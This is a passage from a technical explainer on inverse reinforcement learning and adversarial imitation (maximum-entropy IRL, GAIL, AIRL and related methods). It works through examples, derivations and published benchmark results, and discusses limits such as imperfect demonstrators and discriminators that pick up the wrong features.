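Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum-entropy model's lead on each measure is statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. On the first two measures, the lead over the best competitor is small, at about one percentage point, and predicting from road speeds alone gets 72 per cent of the distance right. The difference in log probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, a typical path is nearly three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. But the paper is inconsistent about whether this last measure comes from the training trips or the withheld ones. Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they describe it as predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths correctly. The 78.79 per cent figure is the average share of distance predicted correctly, and the model matched at least 90 per cent of the route on only about half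 the trips.

The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the Boltzmann-rational model comes from how the two divide probability among paths. Suppose three paths to a destination are equally good, and the first junction offers a choice between path 3 and a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. The Boltzmann-rational driver picks each branch at the junction half the time, so path 3 gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 each. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the Boltzmann-rational split as a defect, known as label bias, because it lets the number of forks affect a path's probability. Their objection is reasonable, but the maximum-entropy split can look odd too. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in the last fifty metres, most people would say that the driver has two routes, yet the model would still send two thirds of the traffic down the shared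 road.

Because the program assigns a probability to every path, it can also predict where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, a destination becomes less likely as the driver makes moves that would be inefficient for reaching it, so a taxi heading west is probably not bound for the eastern suburbs. This inference works well for professional drivers who know the city but less well for drivers who are lost.

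Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) scaled up the approach by fitting a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that the model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### When actions have uncertain results

The taxi study treated the road network as deterministic. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions, an approximation that they justified by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. The action values that result are

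$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \log \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

This formula averages the exponentials of the outcomes, which gives good outcomes too much weight. Suppose a driver can take a bridge, which is always worth 0, or a tunnel, which is worth 2 when clear and −2 when jammed. Each is equally likely, and the driver can't know beforehand which it will be, so the two routes are worth the same on average. The formula gives the bridge a weight of 1 and the tunnel a weight of $0.5e^2 + 0.5e^{-2} \approx 3.76$, so it predicts that the driver will take the tunnel on 79 per cent of trips. It also predicts that the tunnel will be clear on 98 per cent of those trips, as if the driver could choose the traffic. A learner trained on drivers who split evenly between the two routes would wrongly infer a dislike of tunnels worth about 1.3.

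Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by maximising a different quantity. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen by that time,

$$H(A \,\Vert\, S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}),$$

so it leaves out the randomness of the world and lets no action depend on a state that comes after it. The action values become

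$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

with an ordinary average over outcomes, and the model now predicts an even split between bridge and tunnel. When every action has a certain result the two formulas coincide, so the correction changes nothing in the taxi study. Snoswell and colleagues later gave the 2008 formula a rigorous derivation: it is the distribution closest to the environment's own transition probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that still matches the feature counts. That puts the formula on a firmer footing, but it still predicts a lucky driver in the tunnel.

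In a simulated chase among three agents on a four-by-four grid, where moves could fail, the causal model predicted the agents' actions consistently better than a model of the 2008 kind. In a second test, more relevant to imperfect demonstrators, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the actions of an optimal controller for hovering a simulated helicopter and recorded five runs of 100 steps. The causal model learned a cost function from these runs, and the best controller for that function did at least as well as the noisy demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. A learner can therefore outperform its demonstrator when the demonstrator's errors are random noise around good behaviour, as they were by design in this test.

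### The shortcut that drivers do not know

Random errors also have a limited effect in the two-route example. Suppose that drivers prefer A to B by 0.85 but are distracted on a fifth of their trips and choose by coin toss. The share of trips on A falls from 70 to 66 per cent, and the inferred difference falls from 0.85 to 0.66. More coin tosses would bring the inferred difference closer to zero but could never turn a preference for A into one for B.

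Now suppose that B is a shortcut and 60 per cent of drivers have never heard of it, so they always take A. The other 40 per cent know both routes and take the shortcut three times out of four. The overall share of A is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$, the same as before, so the model again infers that drivers prefer A by 0.85, even though the drivers who know both routes prefer B by $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

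The choice of features determines what form the mistake takes. If A takes 12 minutes, B takes 10, and travel time is the only feature, the fitted weight is +0.42 per minute, so the drivers appear to enjoy being in the car, and a planner that maximised this reward would choose slow roads. With a feature for road type, the drivers might appear to like A's type of road. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research for the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, also uses the example of an unknown shortcut. It distinguishes such false beliefs from bad planning, as when risk aversion makes a person turn down the option they would value more on average. A missing feature can have a similar effect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fetches a key before opening a chest, but the data do not record whether it holds the key, so maximum-entropy IRL infers a reward along the way to the key. The causal version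 did much better in that case.

Held-out trips would not expose the mistake about the shortcut, because the same drivers would still take A 70 per cent of the time, as the model predicts. The mistake would show only if something changed, for instance if the city put up a sign to the shortcut. The Pittsburgh results are therefore good evidence that the model predicts taxi routes, but much weaker evidence that its weights are what the drivers care about. That interpretation of the weights is plausible because taxi drivers know their city. But the 22 features leave out the time of day and the weather, as Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge, so a habit of avoiding one road at rush hour can appear in the weights as a dislike of that kind of road.

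One response to this uncertainty is to keep more than one candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior distribution over reward functions and update it on the demonstrator's actions:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}},$$

where $Q^*$ depends on $R$ and the product is the probability of the recorded actions under the Boltzmann-rational model. The method draws samples from this distribution instead of returning a single reward. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's penalised programme corresponds to taking the single most probable reward under one particular prior, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Keeping the whole distribution shows how much the data have settled. If the drivers took A on 7 trips out of 10, and the observer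 began by treating every long-run share as equally likely, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that B has the higher reward. After 700 trips out of 1,000 there would be practically none. The cost is computation, and Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated the method only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs. Nor does it help with the shortcut, where a thousand trips make the observer nearly certain of a preference that the informed drivers do not have. The observer could add the hypothesis that many drivers have never heard of B. But if that hypothesis predicts the same 70 per cent, the trips cannot change the odds between it and a real liking for A, and those odds stay wherever the prior put them.

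## How GAIL matches a demonstrator with a discriminator

Maximum-entropy inference has to solve a planning problem after every change to the reward weights, and it returns only a reward, so an engineer who wants a robot to act like the demonstrator must then run reinforcement learning on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to learn a reward when the aim is imitation. They worked out which policy results from reward inference followed by reinforcement learning, and found a way to train that policy directly. Their method, GAIL, has had many successors. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats adversarial methods and behavioural cloning as the two main ways of imitating recorded states and actions.

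### From an inferred cost to matched behaviour

Ho and Ermon write $c(s,a)$ for the cost of a state-action pair, which is its reward with the sign reversed. The first stage is maximum-causal-entropy IRL, which looks for a cost function under which the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ does better than every other policy:

$$\max_c\; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_\pi\, -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)].$$

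The expectations here are discounted totals over a whole run. The regulariser $\psi$ is a convex function that penalises some cost functions more than others. Without it, a cost function that can take any value at any state-action pair would overfit a short recording. The second stage is reinforcement learning on the resulting cost, which minimises $-H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]$ over policies.

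To merge the two stages, Ho and Ermon first replace policies by occupancy measures. Nothing is lost in the exchange, because an occupancy measure fixes the expected cost and belongs to exactly one policy. Both stages then work on the same function:

$$L(\pi,c) = -H(\pi) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

This function is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so by a standard minimax theorem, the order in which one chooses the cost and the policy doesn't matter. The inferred cost and the final policy form a saddle point, where no change of cost can raise $L$ and no change of policy can lower it.

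Now choose the policy first. For a given policy, the largest value that the last two terms of $L$ can reach depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. This largest value is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, written $\psi^*$, and substituting it gives Proposition 3.2 of the paper:

$$\mathrm{RL}\circ\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E) = \arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}).$$

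The cost function no longer appears in the objective. Apart from the entropy bonus, reinforcement learning on an inferred cost produces the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the demonstrator's, and the regulariser determines how closeness is measured.

With a constant regulariser, $\psi^*$ is infinite for any difference, so the learner has to match the occupancy measure exactly. This is useless in practice because, if the recording holds 200 state-action pairs from a continuous space, the learner would have to repeat those 200 pairs and visit no others. A regulariser can also allow only cost functions that are weighted sums of a few features. The distance then compares only feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, and the features limit how good the copy can be.

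Syed and Schapire (2007) used a version of feature matching in which the weights cannot be negative, so more of any feature always counts against a policy. If a researcher already knows that collisions are bad, this version can use that knowledge to train a policy that has fewer collisions than a clumsy demonstrator. GAIL does not build in this kind of knowledge, because its regulariser allows costs of almost any shape.

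### A classifier as the measure of distance

Ho and Ermon's regulariser $\psi_{GA}$ accepts any cost function that is negative everywhere. Its penalty is the average over the demonstrator's data of $g(c) = -c - \log(1-e^c)$. This looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as $c = \log D$, with $D$ between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise at each state-action pair then simplifies:

$$(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E})\log D + \rho_{\pi_E}\big(\log D + \log(1-D)\big) = \rho_\pi \log D + \rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D).$$

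The right-hand side is the usual training score of a classifier, where $D$ is the probability it assigns to the pair having come from the learner and not from the demonstrator. This classifier is the discriminator. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible one,

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)},$$

which is a half wherever the two visit a pair equally often. Put $D^*$ back into the score, rescale the occupancy measures so that each sums to 1, and write $m$ for their average. The total over all pairs is

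$$D_{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\Vert\, m) + D_{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E} \,\Vert\, m) - \log 4,$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first two terms together are the Jensen–Shannon divergence (Ho and Ermon leave out the customary factor of a half). It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A well-trained classifier therefore estimates the distance between the learner and the demonstrator from samples alone, and the better it can tell them apart, the greater the distance.

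GAIL looks for a saddle point of

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_\pi \log D + \rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D)\big] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ weights the entropy bonus. The name comes from generative adversarial networks (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014), in which one neural network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks, and training repeats three steps.

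1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Change the discriminator's weights a little, so that $D$ rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the demonstrator's.
3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost and improve the policy by one step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at once.

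Each round updates the policy and the discriminator by one small step, so the program never has to solve a planning problem to the end. It also doesn't need the transition probabilities, because it can act in the environment and record the outcome. However, it needs a lot of interaction with the environment. To train a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon ran 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million in all. They report that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO had needed to train the demonstrators from the true cost function, and suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time. Neural networks also break the convexity that the minimax argument relies on, so the loop is not guaranteed to reach a saddle point.

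If the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator's output $D$ is a half everywhere and every action has the same cost. GAIL then has a policy but no usable reward. AIRL, a later method, tries to recover a reward by using a discriminator of a special form.

### Nine simulated tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo and ranged from a two-jointed arm reaching for a target (Reacher) to a running humanoid with 17 controls. For each task, they trained a demonstrator with TRPO on the true cost, then gave the learners between 1 and 240 of the demonstrator's trajectories, each about 50 state-action pairs long.

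Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two feature-based methods, one using Abbeel and Ng's class of cost functions and the other using Syed and Schapire's. The scores below are averages for the smallest set of recorded demonstrations on each of five tasks, and higher is better.

| Task and number of trajectories | Random policy | Cloning | Abbeel–Ng costs | Syed–Schapire costs | GAIL | Demonstrator |
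|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | −282 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher, 4 | −43 | −11 | – | – | −67 | −4 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on the MuJoCo tasks other than Reacher. On Humanoid it matched the demonstrator however many demonstrations it was given, while cloning never got above 60 per cent. Cloning needed less data on Reacher, where it came close to the demonstrator with four trajectories while GAIL did worse than a random policy. A small entropy bonus improved GAIL's raw score on Reacher to −32, which was still far behind cloning.

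The Abbeel–Ng method scored slightly higher than GAIL in 4 of the 12 settings on the three classic tasks, although Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the alternatives there. On the five largest tasks, they trained only one policy per setting, so the spreads they report leave out variation between training runs. That variation can be large. On the Walker task, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories and 1,264 with 18.

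Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had much less success with GAIL on Humanoid when they used it as a baseline for their own method in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Given 64 trajectories, GAIL scored 1,614 on Humanoid against the demonstrator's 5,885, but it reached 89 per cent of the demonstrator's score on Hopper and 81 per cent on Walker. The two groups' set-ups differ in several ways, so this result does not refute the earlier one, but GAIL's performance evidently depends a good deal on how one trains it.

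None of these experiments tests what GAIL does with a poor demonstrator. Ho and Ermon trained each demonstrator on the same cost that they later used to score the learner, so the demonstrators were near optimal by construction, and copying them closely was almost the same as doing the task well. On several tasks the learner scored slightly higher than its demonstrator, by up to 8 per cent on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. An exact match of occupancy measures would give the same score on average, so the match on those tasks was probably imperfect in a way that happened to raise the score.

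### A demonstrator who errs one time in five

Take a single state with a good action and a bad one. The demonstrator takes the good action 80 per cent of the time and slips on the other 20. Suppose that the learner has got hold of a better policy, perhaps from earlier training on the task itself, and takes the good action 95 per cent of the time. The best discriminator gives

$$D(\text{good}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80} \approx 0.54, \qquad D(\text{bad}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.20} = 0.20.$$

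The cost $\log D$ is −0.61 for the good action and −1.61 for the bad one. Because the bad action has the lower cost, the next policy step makes it more frequent. Repeating the calculation for other learners shows where the process ends.

| How often the learner takes the good action | Cost of the good action | Cost of the bad action | Direction of the policy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.96 | −0.34 | towards the good action |
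| 80% | −0.69 | −0.69 | none |
| 95% | −0.61 | −1.61 | towards the bad action |

If the demonstrator acts correctly 80 per cent of the time, the demonstrations help a policy that does worse than that, but using GAIL to refine a policy that already does better will make it worse. The discriminator's output depends only on how often each action occurs, so it cannot distinguish a demonstrator who slips 20 per cent of the time from one who deliberately does something different 20 per cent of the time. In the second case, matching the 20 per cent would be right.

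Inferring a reward and then maximising it would have handled this case better. Given the 80–20 split, the maximum-entropy model assigns the good action a reward $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than the bad one. A planner that maximised this reward would take the good action every time, which is how the learner in the helicopter experiment could outdo its noisy demonstrations. GAIL reproduces the demonstrator's noise as well as the preference behind it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that imitation learning in general does not aim to outperform the demonstrator, though some methods add mechanisms for doing so.

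### How many demonstrations are enough, and for what

Theorists have worked out how many demonstrations adversarial imitation needs, and their guarantees contain the same limit. Li and colleagues analyse an algorithm that learns a model of the environment while it adjusts a reward to separate the learner from the demonstrator. They scale rewards so that the total for a run lies between 0 and 1, and assume that the true reward belongs to some known class $\mathcal{R}$. With high probability, the algorithm returns a policy $\pi$ for which

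$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\big[V_r(\pi_E) - V_r(\pi)\big] \le \epsilon,$$

where $V_r$ is the expected total of reward $r$. In words: whichever reward in the class is the true one, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most $\epsilon$. Leaving out slowly growing factors, the number of demonstrations this takes is

$$N \approx \frac{\sigma_E^2 \log \mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{\log \mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}}{\epsilon}.$$

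$\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward across runs, and $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}$ is roughly the number of noticeably different rewards in the class. Halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many demonstrations if the runs vary, but only twice as many if the demonstrator and the environment are both deterministic. Li and colleagues also prove that, on the hardest problems, any imitation method needs at least on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations.

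They call the result an "$\epsilon$-optimal imitator", a phrase that is easy to misread. It means nearly as good as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator is like. The shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ is

$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi) \le \big[V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_E)\big] + \epsilon,$$

and the bracket is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap. Suppose that the best policy earns 0.9 and the demonstrator 0.6. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ the learner will earn at least 0.55, and about four times as many demonstrations raise that to 0.575. No number of demonstrations takes the guarantee above 0.6.

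The bounds also help explain why cloning sometimes needs fewer demonstrations, even though its bound replaces $\log \mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}$ with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, which is often much larger. If the class contained only one reward, adversarial imitation would become ordinary reinforcement learning and would need no demonstrations. But when the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and the environment is random, cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ in the adversarial bound. Cloning only has to learn which action goes with which state, while an adversarial learner has to match how often the demonstrator reached each state, which depended partly on chance.

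These results apply to an idealised algorithm. A neural network trained by the GAIL loop can fail for reasons outside the theory, even when the demonstrator is excellent.

### Rewards that lengthen or shorten the task

GAIL's reward for each step is $-\log D$, which is always positive. The learner receives no reward after an episode ends, so extending an episode always adds to the total. If the discriminator cannot tell the learner from the demonstrator, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and each step earns 0.69. Ignoring the discount, a robot that puts a cup down in 10 steps then earns 6.9, while one that takes 100 steps earns 69. Some versions use $\log(1-D)$ as the reward instead. This is always negative, so the learner does best by ending the episode as quickly as possible, even by falling over.

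In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) identified this kind of implicit bias and pointed out that it can help on some tasks and hurt on others. In several of the MuJoCo walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a reward just for surviving teaches part of the skill. This may have inflated GAIL's scores on Hopper and Walker, but it cannot explain GAIL's score on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

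Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the learner enters at the end of an episode and never leaves. The discriminator scores that state too, so finishing has a learned value instead of an automatic zero, and the method needs no adjustment for each task. Their algorithm also reuses experience from earlier policies, whereas GAIL trains each time on fresh runs. This reduced the number of steps needed in the environment to a tenth of GAIL's, on average.

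### Discriminators that use the wrong features

A discriminator is trained to tell the demonstrator's data from the learner's, and it can do so using features that are irrelevant to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why this gets worse as training goes on. At first the learner does the task badly, and the discriminator can use that to distinguish it from the demonstrator. As the learner improves, that difference shrinks, and the lighting or the position of a background object becomes more useful for telling them apart. The reward then depends on things the learner may be unable to change, and the learner's performance declines.

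TRAIL gives the discriminator examples that it should not be able to classify. The early frames of each episode are convenient because neither the learner nor the demonstrator has done anything yet, so any visible difference between their frames must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames with an accuracy of at least 50 per cent, training reverses its objective on them so that it stops relying on those differences. The designer has to know which examples carry no information about the task, but doesn't have to list the irrelevant features.

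TRAIL also ends an episode early once the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for ten steps in a row, a deliberate departure from occupancy matching. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator continues to associate success with the demonstrator.

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on simulated robot arms that learned from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on all four main tasks, including stacking and insertion. GAIL with early stopping alone always did worse and failed completely at insertion. Plain GAIL could lift a block, but not when two other blocks were nearby. When the researchers changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, TRAIL still learned to lift the block and did better than the demonstrators, perhaps because early stopping makes the discriminator reward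 success more than resemblance to the demonstrations.

The problem also arises without camera images. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a table-top game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The state was 12 numbers, the positions and velocities of the ball and the two pegs. GAIL learned to hover passively near the centre. The discriminator had learned something useful. When Sohm and colleagues varied only the distance between peg and ball, it always rated closer positions as more like the demonstrator's. But its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, which gave the learner a very weak training signal.

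Sohm and colleagues suspect that the discriminator may have used speed to tell the demonstrator from GAIL's policy. The demonstrator's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, whereas GAIL's policy was allowed up to 1.0 and gave commands at that limit on 99.65 per cent of steps. This explanation is not fully convincing because a discriminator that used speed would almost never be wrong, and the reported accuracy was only 55 to 60 per cent. However, the training program froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's data passed 75 per cent, which could have stopped it from learning the difference. Sohm and colleagues do not treat the failure as a basic limitation of GAIL.

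Cloning also struggled with the same game. As the demonstrations grew from 80,000 to 5 million steps, it kept getting better at predicting the demonstrator's actions on unseen data but did not play better, as one would expect if its errors compound.

### The shape of the reward

Even with a good discriminator, researchers must choose how to turn its output into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this choice strongly affects whether training is stable, and that most researchers have neglected it. Let $\ell = \log(\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$, which is positive where the demonstrator goes more often than the learner. The methods they compare assign very different rewards to the same $\ell$.

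| Method | Reward | At $\ell=-2$ | At $\ell=0$ | At $\ell=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| GAIL-heuristic | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| AIRL | $\ell$ | −2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.27 | 0.00 | −14.78 |
| DAIL | $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,(\tanh \ell+1)$ | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The researchers who developed DAIL used a search program to find its reward function. They asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine and modify existing reward functions, trained a policy with each candidate on a small version of the arcade game Space Invaders, and kept the candidates whose policies came closest to the demonstrator. After 200 candidates and about three hours, the best function brought the learner 20 per cent closer to the demonstrator than GAIL did and raised its normalised score by 12.5 per cent.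 It also outperformed the older functions on most measures in games and MuJoCo tasks that were not used in the search.

They attribute DAIL's advantage to its reward function, which gives almost no reward for bad behaviour. In their experiments, values of $\ell$ near −2 came from almost random actions. GAIL gives such actions 18 per cent of the reward that it gives for a perfect match, while DAIL gives less than 1 per cent, so its policies receive a cleaner signal. However, GAIL did better under two of the five ways of regularising the discriminator that they tried. DAIL's function also corresponds to no known measure of distance between occupancy measures, so it has no theoretical guarantee. Because its reward is never negative, a policy can still gain reward by prolonging an episode.

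A better-shaped reward does not correct for a demonstrator's mistakes. In the 80–95 example, $\ell$ is −0.17 for the good action and 1.39 for the bad one, so any reward that rises with $\ell$ favours the bad action. DAIL's reward is 0.75 for the bad action and 0.19 for the good one. Chirra and colleagues took their demonstrations from successful runs of trained policies, so this problem did not come up.

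### Robots in 2026

In robotics, adversarial rewards are attractive when the learner can see what a demonstrator did but not the commands or probabilities behind it. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. The owner of such a model may let others watch it work without revealing the probability it assigned to each action. Zhu and Wang recorded a capable model once, as 12,800 readings of the arm's eight joint positions. They then trained a weaker model with 7 billion parameters, using rewards from a discriminator that compared the weaker model's joint positions with the recorded ones.

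On a simulated task of putting an object on a plate, the weaker model's success rate rose from 26.2 to 76.6 per cent. The stronger model scored 93.8 per cent, and a method with access to the stronger model's probabilities reached 81.6 per cent with a fifth as many practice runs. These results come from one task, with no comparison to cloning on the same recordings, so simpler training might have done as well.

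Several earlier attempts had failed, and they show that a discriminator's accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. A discriminator that also received the arm's actions reached an accuracy of 0.998, but the policy's success rate stayed at 25.4 per cent. The policy still did not improve with a less extreme discriminator until Zhu and Wang raised the policy's learning rate.

Most of this work takes place in simulation. Sohm and colleagues ran a cloned policy on their physical Klask table but did not run the GAIL policy there. The GAIL policy's commands were up to five times faster than the commands for which they had evidence that the simulation matched the real table. Zhu and Wang mention one exception, in which Takebayashi and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation from a demonstrator with a different body and then tested them on a real robot.

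Joint positions contain no information about the object, so Zhu and Wang's discriminator cannot distinguish an arm that lowers a cup onto a plate from an arm that makes the same movement with an empty gripper. In one recorded test, the model put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The model's success rate was 76.6 per cent, but it fell to 58.6 per cent when only episodes that ended in success were counted. The stronger model had the same fault. Its rate fell from 93.8 to 77.3 per cent on the same count, so even a perfect copy of it would have undone more than one success in six.

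## How AIRL recovers a reward for a changed environment

A copied policy is of little use if the robot will work in a different building or with a damaged leg. The engineer then needs a reward from which the robot can learn new behaviour that serves the same goal. GAIL does not supply one, because its discriminator outputs one half everywhere once the policy matches the demonstrator. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the discriminator a form from which an engineer can extract a reward. This method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds on an earlier sampling-based method for maximum-entropy inference.

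### Estimating the normalising constant from samples

Maximum-entropy inference needs the normalising constant $Z$, the sum of $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}$ over all possible trajectories $\tau$, where $c_\theta$ is the learned cost. Ziebart and colleagues could compute the sum because they had a complete road map. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, wanted to learn costs for real robot arms, which have continuous states and unknown dynamics. They estimated $Z$ from $M$ sampled trajectories:

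$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the sampling policy produces $\tau$. Dividing by $q(\tau)$ corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others.

The best sampling policy for estimating $Z$ is the maximum-entropy policy for the current cost, which is also the policy that the learner is meant to produce. For the drivers who use route A on 70 per cent of trips, $e^{-c}$ is 7/3 for A and 1 for B, so $Z$ is 3.33. A sampler that picks each route half the time gets an estimate of 4.67 from every trip on A and 2 from every trip on B. These estimates average 3.33 in the long run, but their average can be far from 3.33 in a small sample. The maximum-entropy policy picks A 70 per cent of the time and gets 3.33 from every trip.

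Finn and colleagues use this to improve the cost and the policy in turn. The program runs the current policy and adds the new trajectories to its pool of samples. It then adjusts the cost, which is a neural network, to lower the cost of the demonstrations and raise the cost of the samples, giving more weight to samples that the current cost makes probable. Finally, it improves the policy by one limited step and repeats the process. Like GAIL, it avoids solving a full planning problem in each round. With small batches, they also had to include the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise, the network could keep lowering the cost of a demonstrated trajectory that no sample resembled, because the estimate of $Z$ would not rise to counter the change. One of their tasks was to teach a robot to place a dish gently in a plate rack.

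The method keeps the maximum-entropy assumption of a near-optimal demonstrator.

### A discriminator that contains the policy

Later that year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a generative adversarial network with one change to its discriminator. Let $D$ be the probability that a trajectory came from the demonstrator (Ho and Ermon's $D$ is the reverse). The best discriminator is $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and $q$ the learner's. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. But the program already knows $q$, because that is its own policy, so it can fill in $q$ and learn only the rest:

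$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, the value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's classification error is the sampling estimate of the normalising constant. Second, at that value, the gradient of the classification error with respect to the cost parameters equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective, so training the discriminator is equivalent to inferring a cost. Third, the policy's loss, the average of $\log(1-D) - \log D$, simplifies to expected cost minus entropy, plus a constant, so training the policy to fool the discriminator is equivalent to reinforcement learning on that cost with an entropy bonus.

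With $f = -c - \log Z$, the discriminator becomes $e^f/(e^f+q)$. When the learner matches the drivers, $D$ is one half on both routes, as in GAIL. But here $D$ is one half only if $e^f = q$, so $f$ is $\ln 0.7 \approx -0.36$ on route A and $\ln 0.3 \approx -1.20$ on route B. The difference is 0.85, the same as in maximum-entropy inference.

This was a theoretical result, and when Fu and colleagues implemented it, it performed poorly. On a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", it scored 461 against GAIL's 1,359. They found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. AIRL therefore classifies single steps:

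$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$, the learned reward plus an entropy bonus. VICE later reused this discriminator with examples of success instead of demonstrations.

### Separating the reward from the environment

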